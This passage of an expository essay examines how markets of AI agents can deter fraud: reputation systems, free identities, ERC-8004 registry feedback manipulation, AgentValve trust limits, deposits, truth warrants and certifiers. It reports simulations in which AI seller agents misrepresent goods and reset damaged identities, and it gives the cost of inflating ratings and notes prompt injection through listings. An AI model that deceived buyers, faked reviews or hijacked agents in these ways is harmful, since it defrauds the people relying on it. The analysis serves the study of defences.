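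Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large, players stay long enough (α below 0.3) and there are occasional mistakes. Newcomers must do worse on average than established players, to stop established players from cheating and starting afresh. The least wasteful way is to transfer something from newcomers to established players. Limiting newcomers to small, low-stakes deals wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

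In an ordinary market, new sellers can pay their dues by charging lower prices. This would not deter the storm seller, because even a warning it gives away earns the commission of 5 if the shipper acts on it. The shipper would have to check a newcomer's warnings against the weather for a while without acting on them. This works less well when the sellers are software, because an operator could put fifty accounts through the waiting period at once and keep them in reserve, whereas players in the model use one name at a time.

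Entry fees spare newcomers the mistreatment, but they exclude players who have little to gain from taking part. Friedman and Resnick point out that the best fee may keep out poorer players and still be too small to deter the richest. For example, a fee large enough to deter the storm seller would exclude an honest seller of five-cent lookups. Sellers could instead post a bond that they forfeit only for misconduct, but this requires an authority that can decide what counts as misconduct.

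Their preferred solution is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, which an intermediary issues to each person at most once per community. The intermediary certifies the identifier with a *blind signature*, a cryptographic procedure that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. It can check who is asking without seeing the identifier, so the person stays anonymous. Anyone may still use an ordinary, replaceable name, but others will treat it with suspicion. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, because a principal can copy its agent at will.

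### One deceiver with nine names

*Agent Bazaar*, published in May 2026, used a simulation to test whether AI buyers can use reputation against a seller with several free identities. In its "Lemon Market", twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers. Its cars were all in poor condition and worth $5,000 each, but it described them as better in its listings and wrote in a different style for each identity.

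In each round, a buyer saw up to five random listings. Each showed the description, the price and, in some runs, the seller's reputation. The buyer could buy one car or pass. After a purchase, it learned the car's true quality and voted for or against the seller. Reputation was the share of positive votes among the seller's last ten. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new identity that started at 0.8.

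Gemini 3 Flash played the sellers, and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took turns as the buyers. With three false identities, which made up 25% of sellers, the deceiver received less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, or 75% of sellers, it received 10% to 17%, and the Claude and GPT buyers were deceived more often than the Gemini buyers. Buyers therefore resisted much of the deception, but bids also fell from about ten per round to six, partly because buyers declined more of the listings they saw.

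The votes gave honest sellers almost perfect reputations, while the false identities averaged 0.4 to 0.5. Buyers, like the customers in Erlei and Meub's experiment, did not use this information consistently. Avoiding every seller below 0.6 would have excluded many of the fraudulent listings. That cutoff would still miss a new identity at 0.8, and raising it to 0.9 would shut out honest newcomers.

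Better instructions helped the buyers. One prompt warned them that some sellers misrepresent their cars, listed the normal price range for each level of quality, and told them to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. When the deceiver used six false identities and the buyers were Gemini models, this prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%. The buyers, who had been losing heavily, came close to breaking even.

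Training had a smaller effect on detection. Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, raised the share of false identities the model detected from 88% to 92%, even though the number of false identities increased during training. The trained buyer still bought from false identities 11% of the time. It bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so it avoided false identities partly by buying little from anyone.

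The simulation favored buyers in two ways. They learned a car's exact quality immediately, whereas a shipper that receives one false alarm learns very little about the seller. Only real customers could vote, so the deceiver could not praise itself.

### What the ERC-8004 registries record

Public registries for AI agents do not have that second protection. ERC-8004 is a standard for such registries that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It defines three of them:

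- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent and its services. The identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so an owner could sell a good record to somebody with worse intentions.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Each item consists of a number and up to two tags that name what the number measures.
- The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

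*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 items of feedback, but no working Validation Registry. Most agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

The feedback numbers have no common scale. Some are ratings out of 5 or 100, some are yes-or-no values, and 730 record revenue. Even feedback with the same tag can use different scales. On Ethereum, the items tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher.

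The registry accepts almost any number as feedback and, by default, summarises the feedback a user selects as a plain average, so a single item can move a score to almost any value. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 items averaging 99.9, and one new item of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would not help much. To raise an average from m to a target t, a manipulator has to add

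k = n(t − m)/(100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one. The median cost of pushing an agent past 90 was therefore the network fee for a single item: $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. By comparison, the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the manipulation.

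F can't exceed these prices, because a seller with a bad score can pay to repair it instead of opening a new account. By the earlier condition, an F of $0.0027 deters only sellers that gain less than about a quarter of a cent per sale by misleading buyers, even if buyers catch every lie.

The registry does not require reviewers to have bought anything. It blocks only an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating that agent, and an owner can get round this by using a new wallet. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 payments use.

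### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay network fees, and another account has to send it. The researchers identified the first account to fund each reviewer's wallet, then the first account to fund that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to a common source, including sources that funded reviewers on different blockchains.

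| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score due to flagged feedback | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

The last row covers only agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, since the rest had nothing left to compare.

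Sharing a source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers have the same owner. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who use the same exchange can have the same first funder. The rule excludes only smart contracts as funders, so it still counts these accounts. A platform that gives its users money for their first network fees would create the same pattern. Tracing funds back several steps makes accidental links more likely.

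The rule can also miss coordinated reviewers if an operator funds each wallet from a different exchange or through a smart contract. In one case on Base, an operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. The researchers found this group only by tracing the contract's transactions separately.

The behaviour of the largest groups suggests that many of the flags correctly identify coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 feedback items about 312 agents, and 73% of the items gave a score of exactly 70. This feedback is clearly automated and makes up about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain, so the chain's figures depend heavily on how this one group is classified.

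Coordinated feedback is not necessarily fraudulent, since a company that tests agents automatically from many wallets could leave similar records. Flagged feedback raised scores on Ethereum, where the effect was largest for agents that offered a service (a median of 15.9 points). It lowered scores on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed the median score on Base. The case against relying on these scores is stronger than the case that most reviewers are cheating, because evidence of purchases is also missing and manipulation costs very little.

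The researchers recommend fixed scales, a median instead of an average, proof of a real transaction and a cap on the influence of reviewers with a common funder. A median would keep a single extreme value from skewing the score, but agents have only two to seven items of feedback on average, so a manipulator could outvote the honest reviewers for a few cents. Proof of payment is weak if sellers can pay themselves, and according to Ling and colleagues, many x402 wallets already do. Optional proofs have not helped so far. On Base, the rule flagged 92.6% of feedback with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as feedback without one.

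### Limiting payments by trust

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk with all false accounts combined, instead of trying to identify those accounts.

AgentValve is a smart contract that keeps a network of trust between agents. Each link has a direction and a capacity, which is the sum of money that one agent trusts another with. A payment works as follows:

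1. The buyer finds one or more routes of links that lead from itself to the seller and have enough unused capacity between them for the payment.
2. The contract checks the routes, transfers the money and reserves the capacity, so no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount of the payment. Neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, only releases the capacity. Negative feedback destroys it.

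Suppose two honest agents each extend a capacity of 10 to accounts that belong to a fraudster. The fraudster can open thousands of other accounts and give them unlimited trust in one another. But every route from an honest buyer to these accounts has to pass through one of the two links, so honest buyers can never have more than 20 at risk at once. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the money at risk is at most the total capacity that honest agents extend to dishonest ones.

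In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed the same under the system but grew in proportion to the number of identities under two rules that added up positive reviews or reported sales. This confirms that the accounting works, but the tests fixed the capacity that honest agents extended, so they didn't examine whether a fraudster could persuade those agents to extend more.

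A new seller gets its first capacity from a *TrustRoot*, one of a few accounts that everyone assumes are honest. The seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of capacity. A fraudulent seller therefore can't use this first capacity to take more from buyers than it paid to join.

A dishonest buyer can also destroy capacity between honest agents by leaving negative feedback. To trade along a route that uses this capacity, the buyer needs a link from its own accounts to an honest agent, which it can create only by paying an honest seller. If routes can have at most H links, the buyer can destroy at most H − 1 times as much capacity as it has paid to honest sellers. However, a refund could return the buyer's money without removing the link.

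These guarantees require honest TrustRoots, unrecoverable fees, a secure blockchain and buyers that report fraud before the deadline. The last assumption is the hardest to meet in an information market. A buyer that does not recognise a misleading warning will leave neutral or positive feedback, and the capacity becomes available again or even grows. The limit applies only to the money at risk at any one moment, so a seller that passes off its lies as honest mistakes can keep collecting money indefinitely.

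The system is also expensive for small purchases. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a simple payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum network fees, not counting any feedback. This fee can exceed the average x402 payment of $0.055.

There may also be too little existing trust to support trade. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 owners and 1,628 links from transfers between owners of registered agents on Ethereum, treating every past transfer as a successful purchase. Of 100 payments they tried between owners already connected by some route, 44 were impossible because the links had too little capacity. Another 15 failed when they allowed at most four routes of six links each. In a larger and denser artificial network, 85% of payments succeeded under the same limits, so this problem could shrink as trade grows.

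AgentValve limits how much a buyer can lose in payments, but not how much it can lose by acting on the information it bought. Suppose a fraudulent seller of storm warnings pays 3 to join and receives capacity for one sale at 3. It sends a false warning and collects 3 from the shipper and 5 from the insurer. The shipper's negative feedback then destroys the seller's capacity, but the seller is still 5 ahead after the joining fee. An honest sale would have earned it 1.6. The shipper loses 13, only 3 of which is the price of the warning. A higher joining fee would not solve this, because it also buys proportionally more capacity.

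## Deposits, warranties and paid certifiers

Any seller of storm warnings can claim to be 80% accurate at no cost. An honest seller can also afford to promise the shipper money if its record turns out to be bad, because it expects to pay rarely, whereas a seller that constantly issues warnings expects to pay almost every time. A seller willing to make this promise is therefore more likely to be honest.

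Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out when a warranty persuades a buyer who will never deal with the seller again. What the seller earns has to depend on something that happens after the sale and reflects true quality. If anyone can check a claim, such as the weight of a diamond, the seller can guarantee it directly. If checking costs too much, the seller can guarantee against a visible symptom of poor quality, such as a car breaking down. Rational buyers then suspect poor quality from any seller that offers less than full cover, so even a monopolist offers full cover.

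The shipper can tell when a forecast was wrong, even though it cannot judge a forecaster's accuracy from one voyage. A full warranty would refund the hedge of 30 after every false alarm and pay 100 for every storm the seller missed. This would cost an honest seller 0.16 × 30 + 0.04 × 100 = 8.8 per voyage, nearly three times its price of 3. The seller would have to raise its price and become the shipper's insurer. A fixed deposit ties up less money, but it has to be the right size.

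### How large the deposit must be

Suppose the seller with the insurer's commission leaves a deposit D with a neutral party. It loses the deposit with probability q if it always warns and with probability f if it forecasts honestly. Constant warnings earn 6.4 more per voyage than honesty but cost D(q − f) more in lost deposits. The deposit therefore deters them if

D ≥ 6.4/(q − f)

An honest seller earns 1.6 per voyage and loses fD on average, so it stays in the market only if

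D ≤ 1.6/f

Both conditions can hold only if q is at least five times f.

The lower limit is a case of a general rule about punishment. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, state that a penalty deters someone who is neutral towards risk if

penalty/gain > 1/(1 − probability of punishing the innocent − probability of acquitting the guilty)

By this rule, both kinds of error weaken deterrence equally. In their laboratory experiments, where participants chose whether to steal from one another, wrongful penalties weakened deterrence more than the other error did, as theory predicts for people who dislike risk. In a market, wrongful penalties also drive out honest sellers, because a higher f reduces the largest deposit they will accept.

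If the seller loses its deposit whenever a call is wrong, a seller that always warns loses it on 80% of voyages and an honest seller on 20%. The deposit must then be at least 10.7 to stop constant warning from being more profitable than honesty, and at most 8 to keep the honest seller from losing money, so no deposit works. If only false alarms are penalised, the honest seller loses its deposit on 16% of voyages. Both limits are then 10, and at that deposit neither seller makes a profit.

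Judging the seller over several voyages helps because luck averages out. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) makes this point about employers and other principals, who can apply a statistical test to results from many periods. In the table, one deposit covers a batch of voyages, and the seller loses it if more than half of its calls are wrong. The 6.4 and 1.6 in the formulas are multiplied by the number of voyages.

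| Voyages in the batch | Wrong calls that forfeit the deposit | q, constant warnings | f, honest forecasts | Smallest deposit that deters | Largest deposit an honest seller accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 or more | 0.90 | 0.10 | 24 | 46 |
| 5 | 3 or more | 0.94 | 0.06 | 36 | 138 |
| 9 | 5 or more | 0.98 | 0.02 | 60 | 735 |

With nine voyages, a deposit of 60 also deters the cautious seller that adds only occasional false warnings. Keeping out a fraud that cannot forecast takes about 73, because the fraud would earn nothing if it stayed out, so the deposit has to wipe out its whole profit of 8 per voyage. An honest seller usually gets its deposit back, but it never recovers a fee for a new identity.

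These limits assume that the seller chooses one strategy for the whole batch, but a seller that watches its own record can do better. A seller that starts out honest has a one-in-three chance of making no wrong calls in the first five voyages. If it makes none, it can send false warnings on the last four without risking the deposit. Hiding the running score would make this harder. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that patient partners with imperfect information about each other's actions cooperate less when they receive accumulated results sooner. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, conclude that the gains from keeping such results private are small. A seller of storm warnings can also work out its own score by watching the weather.

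Counting wrong calls also fails to expose a seller that skips the forecast and never warns, however many voyages are counted. That seller is wrong only when a storm comes, which is 20% of the time, the same error rate as an honest seller. It gives up the average commission of 1.6 but saves the forecasting cost of 3. The shipper can remove this incentive by charging more for a missed storm than for a false alarm. For example, penalties of 22 and 12 make honest forecasting more profitable than constant silence or constant warnings, even when the shipper judges each voyage separately. This is payment by outcome, with the seller's money collected in advance. An honest seller then pays an average of 2.8 per voyage in penalties, so it needs a price of at least 4.2 instead of 3. The shipper can afford this because the forecast is worth 6.4 and the shipper can keep the penalties.

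The deposit must also grow with the number of customers who rely on it. If ten shippers follow the same false warning, the insurer pays ten commissions, and a deposit sized for one customer no longer deters the seller.

### The e-commerce trust experiment

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, published in May 2026, tested deposits in a simulated shop where ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each condition five times. Sellers had $18 per round to spend on production. A high-quality item cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality item cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. The advertised quality fixed the price, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

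One version of the market relied on reputation. Buyers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each purchase, but sellers could discard a bad record by re-entering under a new identity. Another version added *truth warrants*, which let sellers place a deposit of $8 on a claim of high quality or $2 on a claim of low quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a warranted claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false.

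| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |
| The same with a warrant, after a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

#### What theory predicts

The buyers had more money than they could spend and bought everything on sale, so bad ratings did not reduce a seller's sales or prices. Under reputation alone, a profit-maximising seller should therefore make nine low-quality items in every round, advertise them all as high quality and earn $54. Four honestly advertised high-quality items would earn only $16. If buyers were more careful, they would refuse everything advertised as high quality. Only honestly advertised low-quality goods would then sell, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

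With warrants, f is zero because the true quality is known after delivery, and q is the rate at which buyers challenge false claims. Lying under a warrant becomes less profitable than honestly producing high quality once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. If buyers accept claims of high quality only when they carry a warrant, honest sellers attach one and dishonest sellers cannot profitably copy them. But if buyers purchase everything, a dishonest seller can leave out the warrant and keep its $6.

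#### What the agents did

The table gives averages per run. For the last three rows, the researchers began each run by posting a message in the sellers' shared channel that warned of financial pressure from higher platform fees, competitors' price cuts or an overdue loan. The message did not change the actual costs or prices.

| Pressure on sellers | False sales, reputation only | False sales, with warrants | Sellers' profit, reputation only | Sellers' profit, with warrants | Buyers' gain, reputation only | Buyers' gain, with warrants |
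|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | $1,234 | $1,625 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Platform fees | 7.4 | 0 | $1,506 | $1,584 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,449 | $1,530 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Debt | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,543 | $1,575 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Without pressure, the sellers misrepresented about 13% of the items they sold under reputation alone, far below the 100% that theory predicts. Warrants cut this to 3%. Honest high-quality sales rose from 216 to 365 per run, close to the 400 that the sellers' budgets allowed. The sellers' written reasoning was mostly about repairing damaged trust under reputation alone, but with warrants it was about which quality to produce and about truthful advertising.

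Probably no seller lost a deposit. With warrants and no pressure, the average run had 364.6 honest high-quality sales at a profit of $4 each, 83 honest low-quality sales at $1 and 14 false sales at $6. These add up to $1,625.40, exactly the reported profit, and each forfeited deposit would have lowered the total by $8. The totals under pressure also match the reported profits. Unless those profits leave out penalties, the sellers made their false claims without warrants or the buyers never challenged them. The improvement would then have come from how the sellers responded to the rules, which their instructions explained with examples of the losses, rather than from punishment.

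The sellers also seem to have posted their deposits for free, whereas real sellers have to fund them. With warrants, each seller made about 3.6 high-quality items per round, which used more than $14 of its $18 budget. It could not also have staked $8 on each item from that budget. The researchers acknowledge that their accounting of deposits needs clarifying, and that honest sellers would gain much less if deposits came out of the production budget.

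The effect of pressure is hard to interpret. Warrants made no clear difference in the price war, where false sales varied widely between runs. Under reputation alone, false sales were much lower with pressure than without it, though one would expect desperate sellers to make more of them. Communication between sellers may explain this, but the paper is inconsistent about whether sellers in the unpressured runs could communicate.

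The researchers also asked sellers in the reputation-only market what they would do. Every seller said it would switch to low quality in a final round, and 63% said they would reset a damaged identity. The questions were leading and offered two options, one of them openly exploitative. The sellers' actions are better evidence, and sellers did reset their identities about 11 times per run.

#### Warrants with human buyers

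The warrant design comes from *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), in which 250 people in the United States bought from automated sellers for up to seven rounds. Half saw only ratings, and the rest also saw warrants. A warrant raised a product's sales by 0.31 units per round, compared with 0.16 for each additional point of net rating, and brought the first sale forward by about three rounds. The paper's claim that warrants are nearly twice as effective as reputation is based on comparing a whole warrant with a single rating point, although a seller can collect many points.

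The paper recommends a stake larger than the selling price minus the cost of making the bad product. In its own experiment, a warranted product sold for 12 and a bad one cost 2 to make, so the stake should have exceeded 10, but it was 8. A dishonest seller that lost its stake still earned 2. Because honest production earned 6, the stake was enough to deter a seller that could make the good product, but not one that could only cheat.

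In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (2025), Mehta, Nichols and colleagues also report that staked claims limited deception by AI agents in a marketplace with 250 human participants.

The 2025 design called for a jury of users to settle disputes, but the experiment replaced the jury with a program that knew the true quality. The AI experiment also assumed perfect verdicts. Verdicts on a storm forecast come close to perfect when a trusted weather record exists, but verdicts on which contract is clearer do not. A jury's mistakes would raise f and lower q.

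A rule can also impose a warranty on every seller. Erlei and Meub ran one-shot markets in which expert sellers had to solve the customer's problem, whatever it was. Every customer bought under this rule, even from self-interested sellers, which had attracted no customers without it. These sellers still charged about 8 rather than the theoretically predicted 5, and they still billed for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. The simulation made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved, so the result shows what a perfectly enforced guarantee could achieve, but not whether a deposit could enforce one.

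### Paying for verified facts

A buyer can also pay someone else to check a seller's claims. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, June 2026) proposes that shopping agents use micropayments, for example through x402, to unlock verified facts about a product one at a time.

In one of their examples, an agent looks for a used car under £9,000. The listing shows the model, mileage, photographs and price for free. The agent then buys evidence in order of increasing cost:

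1. It pays the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history.
2. It pays £1.50 for a fuller file with diagnostic codes and tyre and brake measurements.
3. It pays registries, lenders or insurers small fees to check for theft, unpaid finance and past write-offs.
4. If the car still looks good, it puts £20 towards an independent inspection.

The agent stops as soon as a fact rules the car out. For a replacement belt that costs £15 to £35, it would spend a fraction of a penny to confirm that the part fits, £0.03 on a profile of the supplier's reputation and £0.05 on a certificate of materials and origin. The seller also benefits, because an agent that has already paid several pounds for evidence is probably a serious buyer.

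This arrangement could protect buyers from sellers that report only selected facts. If every forecaster had to list its buoys in a standard format, the shipper's agent could ask for a particular reading and treat a refusal as bad news, following Grossman's argument. But a seller could avoid refusing outright by charging an absurdly high price for the unfavourable reading. Ventirozos and Shardlow also expect sellers to charge more for information that leads to sales, which would reward reassuring facts over warnings.

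They name several attacks and leave them for later work:

- Sellers, reviewers and data vendors could collude.
- One operator could post stakes and write reviews under many false identities.
- Sellers could withhold unfavourable evidence.
- Hidden instructions in a listing could hijack the buyer's agent.
- A seller could infer what the buyer is willing to pay from its profile and its questions, then raise the price.
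- The cost of producing evidence could shut out small, honest sellers.

The proposal is a position paper with illustrative prices and no working market or experiment. Reviewers would stake their reputation and lose standing when later outcomes contradicted their reviews. This deters false reviews only where there are outcomes to check them against. The deposit calculation for sellers also applies to reviewers.

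### Who pays the certifier

Bond issuers commonly pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and storm sellers could pay certifiers in the same way. A certifier that earns its fee only when it issues a certificate loses money by being strict. A flat fee, paid whether or not it issues one, removes that loss, but a certifier that rejects a seller may still lose that seller's future business.

Sellers can also get misleading certificates from honest certifiers by ordering tests from several and publishing only the best result. Suppose a certifier tests a forecaster on 20 voyages, ten with storms and ten without, and certifies it if at least 15 of its calls are right. A forecaster that is 80% accurate passes 80% of the time, and one that is 60% accurate passes 13% of the time. If each can use five independent certifiers in this way, the more accurate forecaster almost always gets a certificate,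 and the less accurate one gets a certificate 49% of the time.

In the next table, half of the forecasters are 80% accurate and half are 60% accurate, but all claim 80%. A shipper that follows every warning gains 6.4 per voyage with an 80% accurate forecaster and loses 1.2 with a 60% accurate one.

| What the shipper sees | Share of these sellers that are good | Average value of a forecast |
|---|---|---|
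| No certificate | 50% | 2.6 |
| A certificate from the only test | 86% | 5.4 |
| A certificate from the best of five tests | 67% | 3.9 |

Shopping therefore eliminates more than half the value that certification adds, even though no certifier lies. A shipper that doesn't know about the four unpublished tests will also overpay, because it will value the forecast at 5.4.

Requiring sellers to publish the result of every test they order would keep extra tests from misleading buyers. A good forecaster would pass four of the five tests on average and a bad one fewer than one, so the extra tests would help buyers tell them apart. The rule fails if a seller can order tests under other names and publish results only for the name that passed.

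Buyers could pay the certifier instead, but a certificate is as easy to copy as any other information, so each buyer would rather wait for another to pay. A seller has a stronger reason to pay because it can recover the fee from all its customers through a higher price.

A marketplace could pay for the checks out of its general revenue, but it has its own conflict of interest. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* notes that strict checks on new sellers slow a platform's growth. It proposes letting the platform keep the fees that buyers pay to challenge claims, partly to encourage platforms to adopt warrants. But a platform that depended on those fees would earn nothing if every seller were honest.
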